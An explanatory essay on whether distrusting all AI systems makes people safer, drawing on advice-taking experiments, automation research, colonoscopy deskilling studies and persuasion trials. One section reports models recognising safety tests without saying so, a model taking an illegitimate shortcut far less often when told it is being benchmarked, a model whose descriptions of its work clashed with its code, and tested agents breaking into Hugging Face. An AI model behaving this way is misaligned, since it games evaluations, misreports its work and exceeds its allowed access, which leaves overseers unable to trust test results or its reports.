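# Is blanket distrust of AI systems a sound safety strategy?

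## What is blanket distrust, and how do researchers measure reliance on advice?

Blanket distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) is a policy of treating everything AI systems produce as unreliable, whatever the system, task or track record. Some people adopt it as a personal rule, and some organisations adopt it as a ban or a standing instruction to staff. They do so because chatbots produce fluent text that is sometimes false, and the false parts look much like the true ones. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings with made-up citations, and that a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from the chatbot on its website. Research on whether the policy makes anyone safer draws on two older fields, the psychology of advice-taking and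 the study of how pilots and factory operators work with automatic machinery.

An imaginary skin clinic uses a program that rates photographs of moles as suspicious or harmless. The program misses a melanoma, and the director tells the staff to stop trusting AI. That instruction could mean several things. Under *refusal*, the director switches the program off so that nobody sees its ratings. Under *uniform discounting*, the program stays on, but staff must treat each rating as a weak hint and give the same small weight to every other AI tool, including the drug-interaction checker. Under *universal checking*, staff may use any AI tool, but a doctor must verify each output before anyone acts on it.

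Refusal discards the correct ratings along with the wrong ones, and uniform discounting loses most of their value. Universal checking could in principle keep all of that value, but it takes a doctor's time on every item and works only if the doctor can recognise an error when they see it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification because people can check an answer and still miss what is wrong with it.

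All three policies are "blanket" because none of them depends on evidence about the particular tool. Suppose the director had run the mole program on several hundred past patients, found that it did worse than the doctors, and switched it off. That would also be a refusal, but only of that tool, and for a reason that wouldn't apply to one that performed better.

### Distrust of output and limits on action

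Real policies are harder to classify. In June 2026 Israel's Health Ministry blocked three widely used chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on computers in government hospitals. Although the block resembles refusal, the ministry's stated reasons were cyberattacks and leaks of patient data, according to Hadar (2026), in *Israel blocks public AI tools on government hospital computers*. The ministry told health organisations to move to secure AI tools and described AI as an engine of innovation for the health system. A doctor could fully obey the block and still believe everything a chatbot produced. Motives were somewhat mixed, since the campaigner who had prompted a parliamentary hearing on the subject was worried about medical errors, which the block does little to prevent. Shahar Shelly, who directs neurology at the Rambam hospital, told Hadar (2026), in *Israel blocks hospital AI tools*,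 that the block stops attackers from entering through the hospital network, but that a doctor who relies on AI can receive wrong medical advice whether or not the block is in place.

Blanket distrust of an AI system is a position on how much to believe its output, which is a separate decision from what to give it access to. An AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks such as sending messages or editing files, might give excellent advice about prescriptions but still should not be allowed to change them unsupervised. Conversely, a clinic's staff can disbelieve all of its scheduling agent's output while the agent keeps its permission to cancel appointments, in which case their distrust gives the clinic very little protection. Good reasons for strict limits on access are not automatically reasons to ignore advice.

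Either kind of policy should be judged by whether it makes harmful decisions fewer and less severe, not by how much AI is in use. If the skin clinic switches off its program and the doctors then miss more melanomas than before, the clinic has become more dangerous, even though no patient there will suffer from an AI error. Severity matters as well as number because a missed melanoma is a worse mistake than a needless biopsy.

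### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Distrust can only affect safety if it changes what people do, and often it doesn't. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on AI still cites, defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when they are vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it.

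The opposite case is more relevant to blanket distrust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, cites earlier findings that people accept advice despite reservations about its source. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision), because people can suspect an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without having found anything wrong with it.

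A survey in which most employees say they distrust AI is weak evidence of how many wrong answers those employees act on. Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, while few measured scepticism directly. Evidence that distrust protects people must show both that they distrusted the AI and that their distrust prevented bad decisions.

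### Misuse, disuse and matching trust to capability

The worry that people might reject good machines predates chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, two researchers on human performance with automation, named three ways the use of automation can go wrong. *Misuse* is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is automating a job without regard for the effect on the people who remain in it. Designers and managers are responsible for abuse, which can lead to misuse and disuse.

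Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of disuse, they describe paper mills that lost part of the benefit of automated controllers because operators rejected them. A loss like that doesn't prompt an investigation the way a grounded ship does.

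Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose one in every 1,000 checks has a fault, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of the checks without one. Operators will hear about ten false alarms for each real one. Ignoring the alarm will soon seem reasonable, but operators who ignore it will miss the real fault.

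Lee and See's remedy is to match trust to a system's capability, which they call *calibration*. They define overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capability and distrust as trust that falls short of it, so low trust in a poor system is correct and doesn't count as distrust. They use two more terms to describe how precisely trust tracks capability. *Resolution* is how much a difference in capability affects trust. *Specificity* is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment, rather than applying permanently to the whole system.

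Blanket distrust may be well calibrated for the least reliable tool, but it is weak on the other two properties. A person who distrusts every tool places the same low level of trust in one that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time, and doesn't adjust that level when a new version replaces the old one.

### A judge-advisor study, step by step

Psychologists commonly use judge-advisor studies to measure how much people actually rely on advice. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) describes the procedure. One person, the judge, estimates an unknown quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an advisor's independent estimate and gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. In research on AI, a program takes the advisor's place.

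The first answer is what makes the method useful. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains the problem with simply counting how often people agree with an AI system: agreement includes all the cases in which they would have said the same thing unprompted. With a first answer on record, researchers can count how often people switch to the advice. For numerical estimates they can calculate the *weight on advice*:

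$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose the judge guesses that Lisbon and Warsaw are 2,000 km apart, the advice is 3,000 km, and the judge settles on 2,300 km. The weight is (2,300 − 2,000) / (3,000 − 2,000), or 0.3, meaning the judge moved 30% of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully. The weight is negative if the judge moves away from the advice, and undefined if the advice equals the first guess. The true distance is about 2,760 km, so the judge moved in the right direction but stopped too soon.

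One instance proves little, of course, and the weight alone does not show whether a judge listened too much or too little. For that one needs to know how good the advice usually is. Bednarik and Schultze work out the ideal weight for a simple case, in which the judge's and the advisor's errors are independent and neither person errs systematically in one direction. Accuracy is then a matter of error variance, the average squared distance from the truth, and the best weight on the advice is

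$$\frac{\text{judge's error variance}}{\text{judge's error variance} + \text{advisor's error variance}}$$

If the judge and the advisor are equally good, the judge should move halfway toward the advisor's answer. If the judge's variance is 3 and the advisor's is 1, the judge should move 75% of the way, and the variance of the final answer falls to 0.75, lower than either's alone.

Under the same formula, a person who discounts all AI advice uniformly, giving it a weight of 0.1, acts as if every system's error variance were nine times their own. That may be true of some systems, but with the more accurate advisor in the last example, a weight of 0.1 leaves a variance of 2.44, while the best weight would give a variance of 0.75.

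In this model, the best weight for advice is never exactly zero, because even a poor independent estimate carries some information. This is a strong result against refusing advice, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Those assumptions fail if the advisor errs consistently in one direction, if its mistakes coincide with the judge's, or if the judge misjudges the difference in their abilities. Bednarik and Schultze show that weighting by a badly mistaken estimate of that difference can be worse than simply averaging the two opinions.

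### Four outcomes and two skills

Many decisions are binary, such as whether to send a patient for a biopsy. To measure reliance in these decisions, researchers look at cases where the person's first answer and the advice disagree, then sort them by which was right and whether the person followed the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes this way. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice are the two good outcomes. *Overreliance* means following wrong advice, and *underreliance* means rejecting right advice.

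Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide numbers to put in the cells. They pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on two-way choices, among them whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether a video was a deepfake and whether an offender would be rearrested. The AI advice was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases it was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and people switched to it in only 34% of those. In another 13% the advice was wrong and the first answer right, and there people held firm 80% of the time. Multiplied out, that gives roughly the following for every 100 decisions:

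| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance: 7 | Underreliance: 14 |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance: 3 | Correct self-reliance: 10 |

In the remaining cases the person and the AI system agreed from the start.

If these people had refused all advice and kept their first answers, they would have avoided the 3 errors of overreliance but lost the 7 corrections. Refusal would have left them worse off unless an error of overreliance did well over twice as much harm as a missed correction. A less accurate AI system would change that balance. The table also averages results from quite different tasks and systems, so the conclusion may not hold for a particular clinic. The wider literature is similarly limited, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

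The table also shows that how well people use advice depends on both *discrimination*, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and *response bias*, a general tendency to accept or reject advice regardless of its quality. In the pooled data, people followed opposing advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Perfect discrimination would give 100% and 0%, so the 14-point gap reflects limited discrimination. Both rates are low because people were biased towards rejecting advice, which fits the much-studied reluctance known as algorithm aversion. Someone with no discrimination would follow right and wrong advice equally often, and could change only the overall rate at which they followed advice.

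Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, describes the trade-off between the two exactly, but blanket distrust can be assessed without it. Refusal sets both percentages to zero, and uniform discounting lowers both, but neither gives a person a new way to tell good answers from bad ones. Universal checking might, because a check can turn up new information. The question is whether distrust makes people better at identifying wrong advice or only makes them reject more advice, both right and wrong.

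## Why might distrusting every AI system make people safer?

If wrong AI advice does enough harm, people who can't tell it from right advice may be safer rejecting all of it, even if distrust doesn't improve their judgment. The case for blanket distrust therefore requires evidence that people handle AI advice badly, or that using AI harms them even when the advice is good, and researchers have found some evidence of both.

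### Fluent wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants all got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could put each question to a chatbot, and the rest worked alone. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in online text so that the chatbot's model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers, and it was wrong almost every time.

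In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the chatbot declined 6%. The chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had recorded in advance. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

People with the chatbot attempted more questions and got fewer of them right. Among participants with no money at stake, those working alone answered 27.5% correctly and those with AI 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Some people with the chatbot must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, so it did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

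Paying for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When the researchers repeated these terms before every question, people consulted the chatbot on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, got 16% right instead of 11%, and declined 8% instead of 2%. But people without the chatbot, on the same terms, declined 41% and got 27% right, so they answered about a third of the questions wrong, compared with about three-quarters for people who had it.

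In the last experiment, the chatbot's advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search results, and it had the same effect. Unpaid participants who saw it declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for those who saw no advice.

In ordinary life, following a good chatbot is often sensible, so frequent agreement with one may be a sign of good judgment. These results are easier to interpret in that respect because all the advice was bad, so its quality can't explain the agreement.

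The participants, however, didn't know that the advice was bad. As far as they knew, the chatbot was as reliable as the ones they used elsewhere, and when the researchers tried the questions on three stronger models, those models were often right on all but the hardest. Someone who follows a system that is right nine times in ten will look gullible in an experiment that includes only its errors. The design can measure overreliance but not underreliance, and refusal was bound to come out ahead. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. How people answer a film question for ten cents is also weak evidence of what a doctor would do with a patient's health at stake.

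An experiment that mixes good and bad advice gives a fairer test. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three such experiments, with 1,372 participants. They studied what they call *cognitive surrender*, which is adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish this from using a tool for a defined task, as people do with a calculator. Their problems came from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

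Hidden instructions made the AI assistant give the right answer on some problems and confidently give a tempting wrong answer on others. In the first experiment, people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with access opened the chat on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80%.

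The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence because the wrong advice matched a mistake that many people make on their own. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. People in this experiment accepted nearly all the advice they requested, whereas participants in the pooled data from Berger and colleagues rejected most opposing advice. Both groups were poor at telling right advice from wrong.

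Blanket distrust would have lowered people's scores even with an assistant that was wrong about half the time. Averaged across the problems it got right and the ones it got wrong, people with access to it solved about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it, because right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt. Refusing its advice would have been better only if following a wrong answer did considerably more harm than missing a right one. More worryingly, access to the assistant raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

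People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers, as a defender of distrust would predict. But in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each problem whether they had solved it. They rejected wrong advice more often than participants who got neither payment nor feedback (42% of the time instead of 20%) and also followed right advice slightly more often (92% instead of 88%). This is better than we would expect from a general lowering of trust, which would probably lead people to reject more wrong advice but follow less right advice.

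Long before chatbots, automation researchers described a similar problem they called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* attributes such behaviour partly to limited time and attention, since people may accept the machine's answer by default when a task demands more than they can give. The paper also uses language models to sort 1,339 cases from the AI Incident Database, with one of the researchers validating the ratings, and finds that overreliance has made up a sustained share of reported incidents over the past decade. The database probably misses most cases of disuse, however. Automation bias also varies with circumstances. In an experimental study from 2000 cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, people made fewer errors of this kind when they had to answer for their accuracy.

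### Losing the skill to work unaided

Relying on AI could weaken people's skills even when its advice is right, whereas overreliance does damage only when the advice is wrong. A doctor who lets a program look for growths may get worse at finding them alone, and patients will be harmed when the program is unavailable or makes a mistake. Refusing AI from the start would prevent this loss of skill.

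The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 they introduced a program that marks possible polyps on the screen, and switched it on only on randomly chosen days. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

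In one experiment, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when a program was also looking for polyps. In another, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. If doctors search less thoroughly with the program on, the habit could plausibly carry over to days when it is off.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI program's arrival from the effects of other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex, but no adjustment can remove differences that nobody recorded. Doctors still found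 the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

The results of the examinations with AI are also hard to explain. In the later months doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, compared with 28.4% when they worked without AI in the earlier months, even though a randomised trial had found that the same program raised detection by about a fifth. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials of these programs may have overstated their benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups had got worse at working unaided.

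A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a detection program, then with one, then without it again. The measure was the share of examinations that turned up a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
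|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last phases. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and the other three got better. The trial has its own weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and beginners would probably have improved over two years anyway.

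The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later got better results, though the study included only six people. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

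The concern also applies to skills other than finding polyps. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* contrasts the loss of a narrow skill, such as mental arithmetic, with a broad decline in reasoning, writing and judgment. People can safely lose mental arithmetic because calculators are reliable, but they need the broader skills to notice when a chatbot is wrong. A broad decline would therefore make every other problem with AI advice worse. Evidence of such a decline would be a strong argument for refusing to use AI, but colonoscopy studies are far from providing it.

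Even if AI use were proven to erode skill, that would be a reason to limit its use rather than to disbelieve its output. A perfectly accurate program could erode skill as much as a poor one, and perhaps more, because nobody would have reason to check its output. Doubting every output might not help either, because a doctor who doubts every mark on the screen but still waits for the marks gets less practice at searching without them.

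### Persuasion without accuracy

Even people who have kept their skills must decide which answers to believe, and they tend to judge an answer by how convincing it is. That is risky if a system can be convincing whether or not it is right.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did. Competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved it by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but AI systems still moved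 opinion by 4.6 points more than they did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the number of claims they made. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to human typing speed and message length, that number fell to about 12 and the system did no better than the debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims contributed to the effect.

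The listeners' own judgment gave them little protection against this. Their sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reported earlier and larger experiments with 19 language models, found that the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

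If false claims persuade as well as true ones, feeling convinced by a chatbot is poor evidence that it is right. This is a better argument for blanket distrust than a list of chatbot errors, because it explains why a careful reader might not notice the errors.

This argument is weaker than it may seem, however. The researchers had instructed these systems to win people over on political questions, which differs from answering a question about drug interactions. Accuracy also varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. Humans who made more claims were also more persuasive, so the argument gives equal reason to distrust well-prepared lobbyists. When the 2026 team went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

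It is also unclear whether suspicion would help. The 2026 paper cites earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A person who disapproves of chatbots and knows that one wrote an argument may still be persuaded by it. Of the three forms of blanket distrust, only refusal reliably prevents this, because the person never has the conversation.

### Test results that may not carry over

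People could choose AI systems with a good record instead of judging each answer by how it reads. For new models, though, that record comes largely from tests before release, which are informative only if a model behaves in use as it did when researchers were watching.

There are now reasons to doubt that safety tests show how AI systems will behave in ordinary use, because some models can tell when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Earlier models already recognised many tests and seldom mentioned it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6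 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

There is much less evidence about whether AI models behave differently when they recognise a test than about whether they can recognise one. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's audit linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic published little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

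One small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it). A buyer who saw only the 7% would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating nearly fivefold. The experiment covered a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

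A buyer also can't rely on the model's account of its own work. On other tasks in the same post, Fable 5.2 seemed remarkably honest until a closer look showed that its descriptions of its solutions gave different numbers from those in its code. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* groups this attack with other cases of models cheating on evaluations.

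These findings are a serious problem for anyone who wants to give an AI agent access to a computer network based on a developer's test report. They matter much less for a program that rates moles from photographs, because it does one fixed calculation on each picture and a clinic can compare the results with biopsies from its own patients. Such a program's record may mislead for more ordinary reasons, such as the test patients having different skin tones from the clinic's.

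If an AI system's record is doubtful, people have good reason to seek evidence from outside evaluators and from real use, and to limit what the system may do in the meantime. But a doubtful record is not evidence that the system's answers are wrong.

### A rule that is easy to keep

Perhaps people should avoid judging AI systems one at a time. If they rely on AI only where it has earned their trust, they have to make a new decision each time, often when they are tired or in a hurry, whereas a rule against using AI lets them decide once, in advance. That rule is also easier to remember, and a manager can check whether staff used a tool more easily than whether they used it wisely.

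Distrusting every AI system might make people safer because a policy of selective use could slide into routine acceptance in a way that a ban wouldn't. Some evidence supports this. When Marcoccia and colleagues let unpaid participants choose whether to consult a chatbot, the participants did so on more than five questions out of six, so in practice using it "when I need it" meant nearly always. Experience may not correct the habit. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe *calibration debt*, a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. They argue that smooth everyday use raises reliance, and serious failures are too rare to bring it back down. For example, if a tool fails badly once in 1,000 uses and a doctor uses it ten times a week, the doctor will see about one bad failure every two years, after hundreds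 of good answers. Kasneci and Kasneci offer this argument as a perspective, without measurements.

The nearest thing to a test is Shaw and Nave's second experiment, in which 170 of the 485 participants used the AI assistant once or never. With no time limit, these abstainers solved 51.5% of the problems. This was not significantly different from people's performance without AI, and it did not vary significantly with whether the assistant was right or wrong. Frequent users solved 80.0% when it was right and only 20.4% when it was wrong. Avoiding the assistant protected people almost completely from its mistakes, but when it was right, abstainers scored nearly 30 percentage points lower than frequent users. With 30 seconds per problem, that gap grew to about 37 points, as abstainers solved 34.0% and frequent users solved 71.3%.

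The abstainers had chosen for themselves not to use AI. They trusted it less than the frequent users did and enjoyed effortful thinking more, so the result may not apply to employees whose only reason to avoid AI is a policy. Those employees may also use AI secretly, in which case the policy would not protect anyone.

Refusing to use AI answers is the only form of distrust that is this simple. Hardly anyone could tell whether they had given an AI answer a tenth of the weight of their own opinion, and checking every answer requires deciding each time how thoroughly to check. Even refusal has become harder now that AI answers appear unasked at the top of search results.

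A rule can be simple without banning every AI system. A law firm can forbid its lawyers to cite any case they haven't read, and a hospital can forbid staff to rely on a chatbot for drug doses. These rules are as easy to remember as a total ban, and they leave people free to use tools that work.

### How far the arguments reach

If the director of the skin clinic took all of this evidence at face value, the director could reasonably tell staff not to ask a chatbot questions whose answers they can't check. The director might also ignore a supplier's sales chatbot, since it is designed to persuade, and keep AI agents away from patient records however well they did in the developer's tests. Trainees could spend part of each week rating moles unaided. Each of these measures restricts a particular use, and the director could lift it if the reason for it went away.

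None of this gives the director a reason to throw out the mole program's ratings if they have proved accurate when checked against biopsy results. The particular dangers justify rejecting all output only if the staff can't tell the dangerous uses from the safe ones, or if the harm from mistakes outweighs everything the good tools contribute. The first condition is true for some people. A patient at home with a frightening symptom, no medical training and no record of how often the chatbot has been right may do well to ignore its reassurance and call a doctor. A hospital with biopsy results on file can find out which of its tools work, so it has much less reason to treat them all alike.

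## When does rejecting all AI advice reduce errors?

Refusing AI advice prevents every mistake the advice would have caused, but also every correction it would have brought. It reduces errors overall only if the advice would have caused more mistakes than it corrected. An organisation that records only the AI errors its staff act on will conclude that refusal works perfectly. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to test how well reviewers catch AI errors, similarly notes that a reviewer who rejects everything appears to have perfect detection unless testers count false alarms as well as misses.

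### Accuracy with and without advice

Berger and colleagues give a formula for the comparison in decisions with two possible answers, such as whether to biopsy a mole. They built it to explain why AI advice did worse than having a second person decide when the first person and the AI disagreed. Let $h$ be the proportion of cases a person gets right unaided, and $a$ the proportion the AI system gets right. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the cases the person gets wrong are no harder than usual for the AI.

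If the person and the AI agree, the person keeps the answer. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and the person either switches to the AI's answer or keeps their own. The *hit rate* (HR) is how often people switch when the opposing advice is right, and the *false alarm rate* (FAR) is how often they switch when it is wrong.

There are three ways to end up with the right answer. Both may have been right from the start, the person may have been right and rejected wrong advice, or the person may have been wrong and followed right advice. Adding up the probabilities gives

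$$\text{accuracy} = ha + h(1-a)(1-\text{FAR}) + (1-h)\,a\,\text{HR}$$

For someone who refuses all advice, HR and FAR are both 0, and the formula reduces to $ha + h(1-a)$, which is just $h$. For someone who accepts all advice, both are 1, and it reduces to $a$. Subtracting $h$ from the full formula gives the gain from taking advice instead of refusing it:

$$\text{gain over refusal} = (1-h)\,a\,\text{HR} - h(1-a)\,\text{FAR}$$

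The first term is the corrections that advice brings, and the second is the mistakes it causes.

Berger and colleagues count all errors equally. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe the usual way to relax that assumption, which is to put a value on each outcome and weight it by how often it occurs. Here one extra number is enough. Let $k$ be the harm of being misled by wrong advice, divided by the harm of missing a correction. If being misled is three times as bad, $k$ is 3. Taking advice then beats refusing it when

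$$(1-h)\,a\,\text{HR} > k\,h(1-a)\,\text{FAR}$$

The condition is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. Someone who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4, and someone who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9. Rearranged, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\text{HR}}{\text{FAR}} > k \times \frac{\text{person's odds}}{\text{AI's odds}}$$

Suppose a doctor at the skin clinic is right 80% of the time, the mole program is right 90% of the time, and $k$ is 1. The right-hand side is then 4/9, or about 0.44. A doctor who tossed a coin to decide whether to follow opposing advice would have equal hit and false alarm rates. The ratio of those rates, 1, is above 0.44, so even this doctor would do better than one who always rejected the advice. If the doctor is instead right 90% of the time and the program 80%, the right-hand side rises to 2.25. This doctor should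 ignore the program unless they are more than 2.25 times as likely to follow its opposing advice when it is right as when it is wrong.

### Discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory explains where the two rates come from. Imagine that each piece of opposing advice strikes a person as more or less believable, and that the person follows it if it seems believable enough. Right advice seems more believable on average, but some wrong advice seems believable too. Discrimination, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average believability of right and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written $c$, describes how believable advice must be before the person follows it. Zero is neutral, a positive value means the person tends to reject advice, and a negative value means the person tends to accept it. Researchers calculate both from the observed rates:

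$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR}) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FAR})\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person with a $d'$ of 2 and no bias follows 84% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. A person with a $d'$ of 0 can't tell right advice from wrong advice.

In the pooled data from Berger and colleagues, the hit rate was 34% and the false alarm rate was 20%. These rates give a $d'$ of about 0.43, which is poor, and a $c$ of about 0.63, which indicates a clear reluctance to take advice.

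*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes between the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell cases apart.

A measure meant to help people tell right advice from wrong can instead change only how often they follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the system's overall advice, while others saw more of how it had reached that advice, such as what it had concluded from the photographs alone. Participants who saw what it had concluded from each source followed the advice more often, but were no better at telling whether it was right. People took agreement between the photographs and specifications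 as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not indicate this.

### The pooled data, worked through

In the pooled data, only the AI was right in 21 of every 100 cases, and only the person was right in 13. These observed frequencies can replace $(1-h)a$ and $h(1-a)$ in the formula without assuming that the person's errors and the AI's are independent. Per 100 cases, AI advice led people to correct 7.1 answers and make 2.6 new mistakes, so they got about 4.5 more answers right than they would have by rejecting all the advice.

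The table compares this with other ways of treating the same advice. The "more suspicious" row is a hypothetical in which people's discrimination stays the same but $c$ rises from 0.63 to 1.2, roughly what might happen if a campaign succeeded in getting people to discount all AI advice equally.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Net gain per 100 cases, if $k$ = 1 | Refusal is better if $k$ exceeds |
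|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |
| More suspicious | 16% | 8% | 2.4 | 3.3 |
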